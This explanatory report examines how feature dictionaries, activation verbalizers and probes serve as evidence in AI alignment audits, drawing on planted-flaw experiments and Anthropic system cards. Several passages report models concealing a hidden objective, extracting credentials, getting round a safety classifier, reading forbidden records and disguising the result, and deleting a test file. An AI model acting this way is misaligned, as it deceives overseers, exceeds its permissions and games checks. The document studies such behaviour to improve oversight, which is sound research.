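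Paulo and Belrose saw the opposite in GPT-2, where the older type of dictionary agreed more across seeds. A likely reason is that the TopK dictionaries in the artificial test had exactly the right number of features and the right $k$. Someone training a dictionary for a real model knows neither number and will not get perfect reconstruction either.

Song and colleagues also argue that when outsiders cannot check a feature against a developer's private training data, they would still have more reason to trust one that keeps appearing in independent runs than one that appears once. On real activations, higher agreement between runs also went with more similar labels, so a consistent dictionary would save people from reinterpreting every feature after each run. A developer could train several dictionaries and publish how many of them contain each feature.

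Such figures would help identify results that depend on the random seed, but not faults that the training loss produces. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started a dictionary from the correct features and set the sparsity slightly too high, and training still moved it towards mixtures of those features. Dictionaries trained from different seeds could all share this fault and still agree closely. Absorption could recur in every run for the same reason.

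Newer designs are meant to fix the loss. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries of increasing size, and each has to rebuild the activation with only its own features. The smallest therefore has to learn broad concepts that work without narrower features. Narayanaswamy and colleagues measured absorption in Matryoshka dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on a scale where 100 is best. The score was 90.8 with 20 active features and 99.2 with 160, which fits the earlier finding that sparser dictionaries absorb more. When they masked training tokens, the score with 20 active features rose to 94.6, but with 80 or more it changed little or fell slightly.

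These are good scores, but the dictionaries had only 4,096 features, and absorption tends to increase with size. The study also had no ordinary SAE for comparison, so it does not show how much of the result is due to the nested design. An outsider would have to test a developer's much larger Matryoshka dictionary separately.

### What outsiders can check without a second dictionary

If a developer releases one dictionary for a closed model, with the dictionary's weights and a tool that returns feature values, outsiders can still do some of this work. They can test whether a feature responds to new examples of its concept, train a meta-SAE (which needs only the decoder), and calculate how similar the decoder directions are to one another. But a single similarity score is weak evidence of whether the dictionary is too sparse, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to compare dictionaries trained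 at many settings to find where the score was lowest.

Checking how the seed or size affects a dictionary's features requires another dictionary. If a feature labelled "deception" is active on an answer, an outsider with only one dictionary can't tell whether another run would have produced the same feature, split it into several, or merged it with features for fiction and role-play.

A second dictionary can be informative even if it is smaller than the developer's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries with 32,768 features on 500 million tokens each. Each activation in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers, so storing one layer's activations for 500 million tokens would take about 16 terabytes at four bytes per number. A dictionary of this size would probably miss rare concepts, but it could show whether retraining produces the same features for common ones.

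A developer that does not want to release so much data could train the second dictionary itself, using a seed, size and sparsity setting chosen by outsiders, and release the result. This would show how much the dictionary depends on those choices. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer to follow their instructions, and they would not see what both dictionaries had failed to reconstruct.

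## Audits of models with planted flaws: what each level of access found

A dictionary that changes with its seed or size could still help an auditor find flaws in a model. To test this, researchers plant a flaw in a model, give auditors some way to examine the model, and see whether they find the flaw. Because the researchers know the flaw is there, they can tell when an audit has missed it. They couldn't tell this with an ordinary commercial model, where an audit that finds nothing could also mean that the model is fine.

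### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a test of this kind from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained the model to do whatever it believed its reward model would score highly. (A reward model is a system that scores a language model's answers during training, and its preferences can be mistaken.)

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training. Anthropic first added invented documents to the pretraining text about a research paper, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, like a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, like an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Anthropic then taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal that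 it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor has to discover that the model knows it is exploiting the reward model's mistakes, not just notice chocolate in an omelette recipe.

Anthropic gave this challenge to teams of human researchers. A team with the weights and the training data uncovered the objective, and the team limited to API access did not, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

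This result favours deep access but doesn't show which part of that access mattered. A team can use the weights to compute raw activations and apply any dictionary it has or can train, and it can search the training data directly for the invented documents. Auditors also vary in skill, so a single team's failure could have causes other than limited access.

Unlike people, AI agents can repeat the same audit many times without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. The agent tended to fixate on its first idea, but the success rate rose to 42% when Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. Anthropic had used this model while developing the agent, so the rates may not carry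 over to an unfamiliar model.

Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the training-data search were both key to the agent's success. In one run, the agent began to suspect from the interpretability tools that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model.

### A dictionary trained on the evidence

How much the dictionary helped depended on the text it was trained on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, for the same planted flaw, these agents could succeed with a dictionary trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without those documents.

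Claude 3.5 Haiku is closed, so only Anthropic could have trained either dictionary, and Anthropic knew what it had planted. A developer looking for an unknown flaw would not know which text to add.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a dictionary trained on the planted documents may amount to a complicated search tool for incriminating training data. That would still be useful to outsiders who can't see that data. But the successful audits would then provide little evidence about whether a dictionary can reveal a flaw that isn't described in its training text.

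An independent author has also applied public dictionary tools to a publicly available model with the same kind of hidden objective. *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession* reports features whose values differ between answers in which the model conceals its objective and answers in which it confesses. The author already knew which answers to compare, looked at only one layer, and did not change any features to test their effect. The result is evidence that the dictionary's features vary with concealment, but it does not show that an auditor would have found the objective with them.

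### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried replacing the list of features with ordinary text. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. If $z$ is the text and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}(z)$ is the activation rebuilt from it, training tries to make this loss small:

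$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{mean}\,\big|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}(z)\big|^2$$

They measure success by the share of variance explained:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathrm{mean}\,|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}|^2}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation. The score is 0 if the reconstructor always returns this average and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly.

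The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model they are meant to explain. A fresh copy writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first train both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This typically brings the variance explained to 0.3–0.4. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6–0.8 after this step.

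The text therefore leaves out 20–40% of the variance, and, as with a dictionary, readers cannot see what is missing. It can also contain false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors were common and did not become rarer with training. They put more trust in broad themes and in claims that recur on several neighbouring tokens. A feature value is a simple calculation from the activation, whereas the text can include inferences added by the verbalizer.

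To test whether NLAs help with audits, the researchers used the hidden-objective model again. They trained an NLA and a dictionary on the same layer and excluded the invented documents from both training sets. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with different combinations of tools, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the agent's report identified the root cause.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the dictionary |
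|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could identify the root cause | No reliable improvement |
| All stages of training | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining text only | No benefit, because search alone worked well | No reliable improvement |

The dictionary had features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but the agents' reports cited no feature for reward-model bias in general. The NLA often described the model's behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases", especially on the token that opens the assistant's turn, but it did not significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found.

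Agents that could search only the pretraining text did better than agents that could search everything. The researchers think the agents expected misbehaviour to come from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched there instead of in the pretraining text when they could.

The comparison between the NLA and the dictionary is uneven. Both halves of the NLA began as copies of the flawed model, whose weights already held some knowledge of the invented documents, so the verbalizer's text may draw on that knowledge as well as on the activation. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the flaw, but it means the experiment did not isolate how well each method reads activations.

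The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific biases but did not mention reward models. The researchers had chosen a layer just before the midpoint because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there, a hint that someone looking for an unknown flaw would not have.

An NLA therefore also has to be trained, and whoever trains it chooses the layer, the text and the summaries it starts from. Outsiders can train a dictionary with only a closed model's activations, but training an NLA also requires two copies of the model. With raw activations alone, they would have to adapt the method to start from some other model. A finished NLA from the developer would contain modified versions of the model's weights, so outsiders would probably have to use it through a hosted service.

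The computing power NLAs require is a further obstacle. The reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. The NLA then writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token of a long conversation is impractical. Anthropic has nevertheless used NLAs to audit new models before release, and it has published the training code and some NLAs for open models.

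### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) broadened the test from one hidden objective to 14 behaviours planted in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. It planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents about the model, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

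The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 896 audits in each configuration, 16 per model.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tools needed no access to the audited model's internals. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts, ran them on the audited model, and returned the results to the agent. The most successful tool had the audited model continue raw text outside the chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%.

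The study used Goodfire's dictionary for layer 50 of the original Llama. Goodfire published it before these models existed, so its training text could not have included the planted behaviours. The tool listed the 50 strongest features on each token of 50 generic prompts and dropped tokens whose features had no common theme. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the tool helped little on any type of model.

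Some other tools that read or change activations did better. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Another steered the model in a direction the researchers had computed from prompts that elicit confessions. Each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. On models trained on invented documents and with the weaker of the two methods of training against confession, the five tools that use internals averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat. On models trained with the stronger method, tools that had helped elsewhere often made the agent do worse. Steering the model towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3% overall.

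Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing features with raw activations, since both the oracle and the dictionary read activations from the same models. But the oracle read layer 40 and the dictionary layer 50, so the difference between their results may partly reflect the layer. The oracle is also a trained tool, and the agent received its descriptions instead of the raw activations.

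Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the auditing agent. Agents underused some tools, could not separate useful results from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A more capable auditor might learn more from the same dictionary. Goodfire's removal of harmful features probably had little effect on these audits, because most of those features concerned graphic crime, while the planted flaws were behaviours like flattery and inventing citations.

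### Access, data and compute together

Goyal, Cen and Ho asked how much access matters to auditors with different amounts of data and computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out an audit, and varied each probe's level of access, number of queries and number of parameters. Each level of access included all the previous ones, and hidden layers were added last, starting with the one nearest the output. The probes read raw activations, sometimes compressed, and none used a feature dictionary.

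One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers for this. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends only on the classifier's outputs, which an auditor can see without access to internals. For an audit like this, it would hardly matter whether a developer offered features or raw activations.

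Access mattered much more when the probe had to detect a dishonest developer. This developer answers a query with the classifier's response to a different input, chosen so that the answer changes but still looks plausible. With only the final answer, the probe did no better than chance (AUROC about 0.50). The unrounded output score added 0.08 on average, and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. These gains bring the average to about 0.69, which includes audits with only one query per classifier, where no level of access helped much.

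In this test, the dishonest developer also returned the hidden-layer values from the wrong input, but the probe could still detect that they did not fit the query. Outsiders who receive raw activations might be able to check in a similar way whether those activations are genuine. It is unclear how well this would work for a large language model, because the classifiers had only five inputs and three hidden layers.

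### Detecting lies in four open models

The remaining task in Goyal, Cen and Ho's study used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, a user asks whether a statement is true, and the model has a hidden instruction to answer honestly or to deceive. The probe is given the question and the reply but not the instruction. The researchers averaged the activations over the reply's tokens and usually compressed them to 256 numbers per layer.

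The scores below are average AUROCs for the largest probes, trained on 3,000 conversations per model.

| Model | Reply text only | With word probabilities | With the layer nearest the output | With five earlier layers too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.961 | 0.989 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

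For every model except Mistral, the score rose most when the probe received its first hidden layer, which was 97% of the way through the model. More data did not fully make up for a lack of access. The probe averaged 0.904 with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, but 0.924 with 100 conversations and a single hidden layer. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 on average.

Mistral seemed to need more layers than the others, but compression may explain most of this. A linear probe trained on Mistral's full activations scored 0.994 with activations from one hidden layer and 0.997 with all six. With compressed activations, the scores were 0.971 and 0.992. A developer that shares compressed activations could therefore lead outsiders to think they need more layers than they do.

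The probes scored lower on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. When Goyal, Cen and Ho tested them on three such kinds, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Not every model had usable examples of each kind.

| New kind of lie | Model | Reply text only | All hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question | Llama | 0.539 | 0.559 |
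| | Mistral | 0.405 | 0.678 |
| | Qwen | 0.628 | 0.870 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a dangerous question | Llama | 0.411 | 0.492 |
| | Mistral | 0.455 | 0.471 |
| | Qwen | 0.530 | 0.743 |
| Describes itself falsely | Llama | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| | Gemma | 0.654 | 0.793 |

All the scores in the right-hand column are higher than those for text alone, but more access did not always raise the score. On wrong answers, the probe for Llama scored 0.570 with word probabilities but 0.492 when it also used the hidden layers. For Mistral, the score fell from 0.558 to 0.471, slightly worse than guessing. Training on more conversations also made probes with hidden layers slightly worse on new kinds of lie on average, although it helped in some cases.

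Goyal, Cen and Ho suggest that the probes learned something specific to the training lies, perhaps the instruction to deceive. This is plausible because the instruction was in the models' input when they produced the activations, even though the probes never received it as text. A probe could score 0.99 by detecting that the model had been told to lie, but the other lies about dangerous questions came with no such instruction.

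Access to raw activations is of limited use for building a lie detector unless an outsider also has varied examples of lying. Goyal, Cen and Ho argue that rules for audits should specify access, data and compute together, whether the auditors are evaluators embedded in the company or a larger group of outsiders with less access.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compared auditors who had only a dictionary's features with auditors who had the raw activations of the same model, and no other published study seems to have done so. The probe experiments on Gemma 2 did compare features with raw activations, but the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect, which auditors usually don't know when they start.

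Most of what such an experiment needs is already public. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, agent and evaluation framework, and Goodfire's dictionary covers the same Llama model. The organisers would run the models themselves and keep the weights from the auditors, as a developer of a closed model would. They could then assign auditors at random to four groups, all of which can chat with the model:

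- **Chat only:** the auditors get no internals.
- **Features:** they also get labels and feature values on their own prompts.
- **Raw activations:** they get the activations from the dictionary's layer, but no dictionary.
- **Both:** they get the activations, the labels, and the encoder and decoder.

The groups should have the same time and computing budget, but the amount of raw activations they receive should vary, from enough to train linear probes to enough to train a small dictionary. With a fixed amount, raw activations could look useless or decisive depending on how much the organisers chose to provide.

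The dictionary should vary too. One version could be trained on text about the planted behaviour and another trained without it, as in Anthropic's work with the hidden objective. In a third, the organisers could delete the features most closely related to the behaviour without telling the auditors. This would show whether auditors with features alone notice the gap, and whether raw activations let the other groups find the behaviour anyway. Some of the models should have no planted flaw, so that auditors who report a problem every time do not get a perfect score.

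The group with features might well do better at first, while the group with raw activations might do better once its auditors have a specific suspicion to test. To detect both effects, the organisers would have to record when auditors first thought of the right explanation and whether they confirmed it.

Using AI agents as auditors would make the experiment affordable. If one group succeeded in 35% of audits and another in 45%, each group would need about 370 independent audits for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AuditBench ran more than that, with 896 audits per set of tools, but audits of the same model tend to succeed or fail together, so adding models would help more than repeating audits of the same ones. A few human teams would also be worth including, because AuditBench's agents sometimes failed to use good evidence they had found.

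## Feature labels as safety evidence in Anthropic's 2026 system cards

Nobody has planted flaws in a commercial model, so when its developer reports that a deception feature became active, there is no known answer to check the report against. Anthropic publishes this kind of evidence in its system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. In February 2026, it experimented with features as one of several tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which looked for misbehaviour and hidden goals. It used them much more extensively in April, in the 244-page card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it held back from general release.

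### How Anthropic flagged transcripts

Anthropic trained the Mythos dictionary on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, using a snapshot from post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant). It chose in advance which concepts to monitor, including reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, distress and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested). An automated pipeline built contrastive pairs for each concept, which Anthropic used to find matching features. Anthropic also added features that its staff had noticed while studying individual transcripts.

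The monitoring had four steps:

1. Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and recorded each feature's highest value anywhere in the transcript.
2. It flagged a transcript if that value was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
3. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and Anthropic dropped those with an uninteresting cause, such as a model reading about deception or writing a deceitful character.
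4. After a further filter for notable behaviour, people read the most concerning clusters.

A flag at step 2 is weak evidence by itself. For any one feature, about 1 in 100 ordinary transcripts would pass the threshold. With 50 independent features, the chance that at least one flags an ordinary transcript is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Long transcripts also have more chances to produce a high value. Most of the selection therefore happens in the later steps, which depend on Claude's judgement of why a feature activated. Anthropic doesn't report how many features it monitored or how many transcripts it flagged, and it presents its cases as a few examples out of many.

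Anthropic states that it fixed some of the training problems that feature values revealed, but never used those values directly as a training signal. This matters because training against a feature could teach a model to misbehave without activating it.

In one of the published cases, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria for scoring it. In another, the model had to do a task in a web browser, found its tools inadequate, and opened an application finder to run shell commands. Features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" were active. Anyone can confirm from the transcripts what the model did, so the labels only had to be good enough to help someone find the right transcripts.

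### The "guilt and shame" feature

A third case depends more on the label being accurate. Anthropic had given the model a coding task that involved deleting files, but a bug left it without a tool to do so. The model emptied the files instead. While it was considering this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active.

Anthropic accepts that emptying the files was a valid solution, but is concerned that the model ignored an implied restriction and internally represented doing so as morally wrong. Rewarding such an episode could teach the model to disregard other instructions. The transcript shows the emptied files, but the claim about what the model represented depends on the feature.

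Readers of the card can see the feature's strongest example texts and the output words it promotes. *White-Box Interpretability*, a web summary of the card, identifies it as feature 96697 and describes it as active on terms like "dishonest". The feature may therefore have been active because the model was assessing whether an empty file would be a dishonest substitute for a deleted one, and concluded that it would not. Or the feature may respond to words about dishonesty whatever the model concludes. Under either explanation, the episode gives much less reason to worry about training on it.

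Some simple tests could help separate these readings. Researchers could repeat the task with explicit permission to empty the files. If the feature is just as active, it is probably not tracking a judgement that the act is wrong. They could also put the word "dishonest" into unrelated text and check whether the feature activates. Both tests need only feature values on new prompts, which is level 2 access. With steering, researchers could also turn the feature down and see whether the model still empties the files. Anthropic reports none of these tests for this feature.

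Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic interprets similar evidence more cautiously. A safety classifier had blocked the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script, and the model planned to have the user add the setting at launch. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active. But Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, much like the one in its natural language autoencoders, and its descriptions suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked getting around a check, but not a belief that doing so was wrong. The same distinction might apply to the emptied files, for which the card gives no verbalizer output.

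### Steering, and features that stay silent

In addition to labeling features, Anthropic changed the model's activations for some of them. In one episode, a user asked the model to fix a bug and push a signed commit (a code change with a cryptographic signature). The model lacked the credentials and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active. From the label alone, a reader might expect that turning the feature up would make the model more reckless.

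Anthropic reduced the model's search for credentials both by turning the feature down and by turning it up. The model pursued the task by ordinary means when the feature was turned down, and more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused when it was turned up. In some other settings, a moderate increase made misbehaviour more common, while larger increases mostly produced refusals. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative attitude to it. It adds that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, so a result from one version of the model may not hold for the next.

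In the card, Anthropic also draws conclusions from features that were inactive. In one transcript, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, but it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer to its task. The model submitted this answer and widened the confidence interval so the result would not look suspicious. No concerning feature was active when the model wrote the search, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the search was an accident.

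In another transcript, the model deleted a test file while the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader on about 10% of tokens. No feature for awareness of a grader was active. This time Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the dictionary lacked such a feature, possibly because it was too small to learn one.

These two inferences are more consistent than they look. In the database case, features for cheating and privileged information became strongly active as soon as the answer appeared, so the dictionary could evidently represent something relevant. Nobody had shown that a suitable feature existed in the grader case. Still, a cheating feature that responds to having an answer might not respond to planning to get one, and outsiders cannot test whether it does.

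All these analyses used early versions of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic warns that the final version may behave differently. Anthropic had not seen the cover-ups in the final version.

### Later cards

Nine days after the Mythos card, Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic again used contrastive pairs to find features for the same list of concepts, and the new card refers readers to the Mythos card for the method.

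Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties in its executive summary. It is unclear how much labelled features contributed to that judgement, or whether Anthropic used them in the same way for Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

### How a label can mislead

Language models write most feature labels, using example passages. In one procedure that EleutherAI tried, the model lists a few tokens that stand out, notes what the passages have in common, lists the words the feature makes more likely, and then writes the label. Researchers can also show the model how strongly each token activates the feature. In its account of the Mythos methods, Anthropic does not explain who or what wrote the labels.

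Such a label can mislead even if everyone acts in good faith and nobody has removed features the way Goodfire did. Suppose a feature is labeled "guilt" because its strongest examples are all confessions from novels. The label is too narrow if the feature also activates, more weakly, on apologies for a late reply, and too broad if the feature doesn't activate on reports of guilty verdicts.

As with the "stop" feature, the usual scoring may not reveal the second problem. A judge using the label "guilt" to sort ten confessions from ten random passages about football and the weather would get all 20 right. If the other ten passages were instead court reports that do not activate the feature, the judge might put all 20 in the same group and get only 10 right.

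In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) search for near misses like these, using similar sentences that leave the feature inactive. They find that existing methods tend to produce labels that are too broad and to overlook features with several meanings. They got better results by writing labels as separate components and refining them step by step. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) also discusses pitfalls in scoring and offers guidelines for labels that hold across a wider range of activating texts.

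Tian and colleagues tested feature sensitivity, the share of similar new passages that activate a feature. They used a language model to write the new passages, and in early trials they gave it automatic labels along with example passages. With the labels, the new passages were less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were too general, so the researchers dropped them.

A feature with a perfect label could still be unreliable, because some easily interpreted features in that test did not activate on most of the new passages. A feature's interpretability score had a correlation of only 0.24 with its sensitivity. Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 in Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 65,000 features, but 0.85–0.87 in those with a million.

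The Mythos dictionary is probably larger still. *White-Box Interpretability* lists feature number 1,655,515, so if the numbers are positions in the dictionary, it has at least 1.6 million entries. We cannot infer its sensitivity from this, because the model and training differ from those in that test, and the test's short passages are very unlike the long coding sessions Anthropic examined.

### Features that respond to a cue

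Anthropic chooses features using contrastive pairs, which can differ in vocabulary and style as well as in the intended concept. The features that best separate the pairs may therefore respond to vocabulary or style. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, using candidate reasoning features they had chosen by a similar contrastive method.

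They give a mathematical reason to expect the problem. In their simplified model, an activation during reasoning has two parts:

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and $a$ is the cue's strength. The random vector $\mathbf{g}$ is everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, and $b$ is its strength. This vector has an average squared length of 1, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. The dictionary has a perfect feature for each direction, and its sparsity penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature values' sizes. The best code under this penalty moves every value towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller than that to zero.

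With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the cue's value falls from 1 to 0.9, so it keeps 81% of its squared length. If the reasoning is spread over 100 directions, each has a typical size of 0.1, exactly the cut-off, and their theorem limits what survives to 48% of the squared length on average. With 900 directions, the typical size is 0.033 and the limit falls to 0.3%. The dictionary then captures the word "wait" but almost none of the reasoning, although it contains every direction needed to represent both.

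Ma and colleagues selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They found the tokens that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into non-reasoning text. Between 45% and 90% of the features responded, depending on the combination. For the remaining features they examined, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. No feature met all their criteria for tracking reasoning.

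The criteria were deliberately strict, and reasoning may be more varied than deceit or rule-breaking. Anthropic also removed clusters in which the model was only reading about a concept, which should have excluded many features that responded only to a word. But this check would not catch a feature that responds to the word "dishonest" in the model's own deliberation. Inserting tokens and paraphrasing the transcript would test for this directly, again with level 2 access.

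### Labels from the weights

Researchers can also try to work out what a feature does without collecting examples. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compares a feature's encoder weights with the model's input token vectors to find which tokens should activate the feature. It also compares the feature's decoder direction with the weights that produce output tokens to find what the feature makes the model more likely to write.

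A feature counted as semantic if its ten strongest tokens had similar spellings and, to the model, similar meanings, and if its effect was concentrated on few tokens. Based on output tokens, about 24% of features in the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries and 26% in the 9B dictionaries qualified. Llama 3 70B judged a sample without seeing the results, and its judgments mostly matched them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

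They then removed semantic features from the model's activations and measured how much the score for each feature's top token changed. In 88–100% of comparisons, the change was larger for the semantic feature than for a matched feature that had failed the test. The median change was 0.8–7.1 for semantic features and 0.02–0.13 for the matched features.

The remaining three quarters may still be meaningful. A feature may respond to a context that no single word captures, or mainly affect which earlier tokens the model attends to. The share also depends on where Liu and Deng set their thresholds. But the share suggests that a short phrase often describes a feature incompletely, even when it describes the example texts well.

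A related method trains a language model to write labels directly from decoder directions. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method also works on features not seen in training, on separately trained dictionaries and, with a small adapter, on other models' features. It does not require choosing example texts, but its explanations need testing like any others.

Someone outside a closed model's developer could not easily use either method, because both require level 3 access to get the dictionary's weights. Liu and Deng's method also requires the model's input and output weights. The Mythos card includes some output effects for the features in its figures, so readers have a selected part of this evidence.

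### Emotions or situations

A label can also fit the examples and still name the wrong kind of thing. The same activation might fit both "guilt", which describes an emotion, and "a substitute for the requested action", which describes a situation. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raises this question about the emotion vectors, another tool in the Mythos card. Anthropic computes these vectors from the model's activations on stories about characters who feel a given emotion, not from a feature dictionary.

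Anthropic found that steering with vectors such as "peaceful" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. In other tests, a desperation vector rose as the model repeatedly failed a task, then fell when it found a way to cheat. One interpretation is that the model has functional emotions, internal states that affect its behaviour somewhat as emotions affect people's. The alternative is that the model represents situations, such as having few options left or knowing that someone is watching, and that emotion vectors pick up part of these representations because people describe such situations in emotional language.

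Peiris notes that steering towards "perfectionist", a personality trait, had the same effect as steering towards paranoia. Both may simply put the model in a situation that calls for care. In earlier Anthropic research, steering towards desperation increased cheating, but the model's text did not sound desperate. This does not fit the first interpretation well, because the researchers defined functional emotions partly as patterns of expression.

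Other parts of the argument are weaker. Peiris finds it anomalous that vectors for hope and satisfaction rose as the model presented an incorrect proof, but a person who believed the proof was right would also feel satisfied. One can also make the situational account fit almost any result by describing a suitable situation. Anthropic cautions that the vectors respond to the emotions of any character in the text, including the user, and does not treat them as evidence about subjective experience.

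The published results can't settle the matter, partly because Anthropic reported different tools for different episodes:

| Episodes in the Mythos card | Emotion vectors | Dictionary features | Verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covering up a permissions workaround | No | Yes | Yes |
| Covering up access to the answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated failure, then reward hacking | Yes | No | No |

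Peiris proposes filling these gaps. If the emotion vectors stayed flat during the cover-ups while the concealment features were strongly active, then monitoring emotions would miss some of the most worrying behaviour. The tests need different things from Anthropic:

| Proposed test | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Apply the emotion vectors to the cover-ups | Raw activations from those transcripts |
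| Measure how similar the concealment features' directions are to the emotion vectors | The decoder and the emotion vectors |
| Check whether reward-hacking features become active before desperation rises | Feature values on the task-failure transcripts |
| Use both tools on simulated war games | Running the model on new prompts with both tools |

The second test would take very little work, because Anthropic has already made this comparison for the "unsafe and risky code" feature. Its ten closest emotion vectors were all negative and intense. The top three were hateful, disgusted and enraged, each with a cosine similarity of 0.13. Each therefore accounts for less than 2% of the feature direction's squared length, so even this feature is mostly something other than any one emotion.

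Peiris notes that Anthropic may already have the results internally. Outsiders could not run the first test with labelled features alone, but they could if Anthropic shared raw activations and the transcripts, because they could then compute emotion vectors from their own stories.

### What METR had for its review

Anthropic also relied on its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in a sabotage risk report, which considers whether the model's autonomous actions could contribute to a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the 3 March 2026 version of the report.

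Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, including five passages missing from the public version, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also shared a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and answered more than two dozen questions. METR also drew on the system card, outside research and its own tests of the model. The review does not list any activations, feature values or dictionary among its evidence, and nothing else in it indicates that Anthropic shared them.

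These are METR's ratings for the claims that depend on the alignment assessment:

| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assessment, including interpretability work, found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
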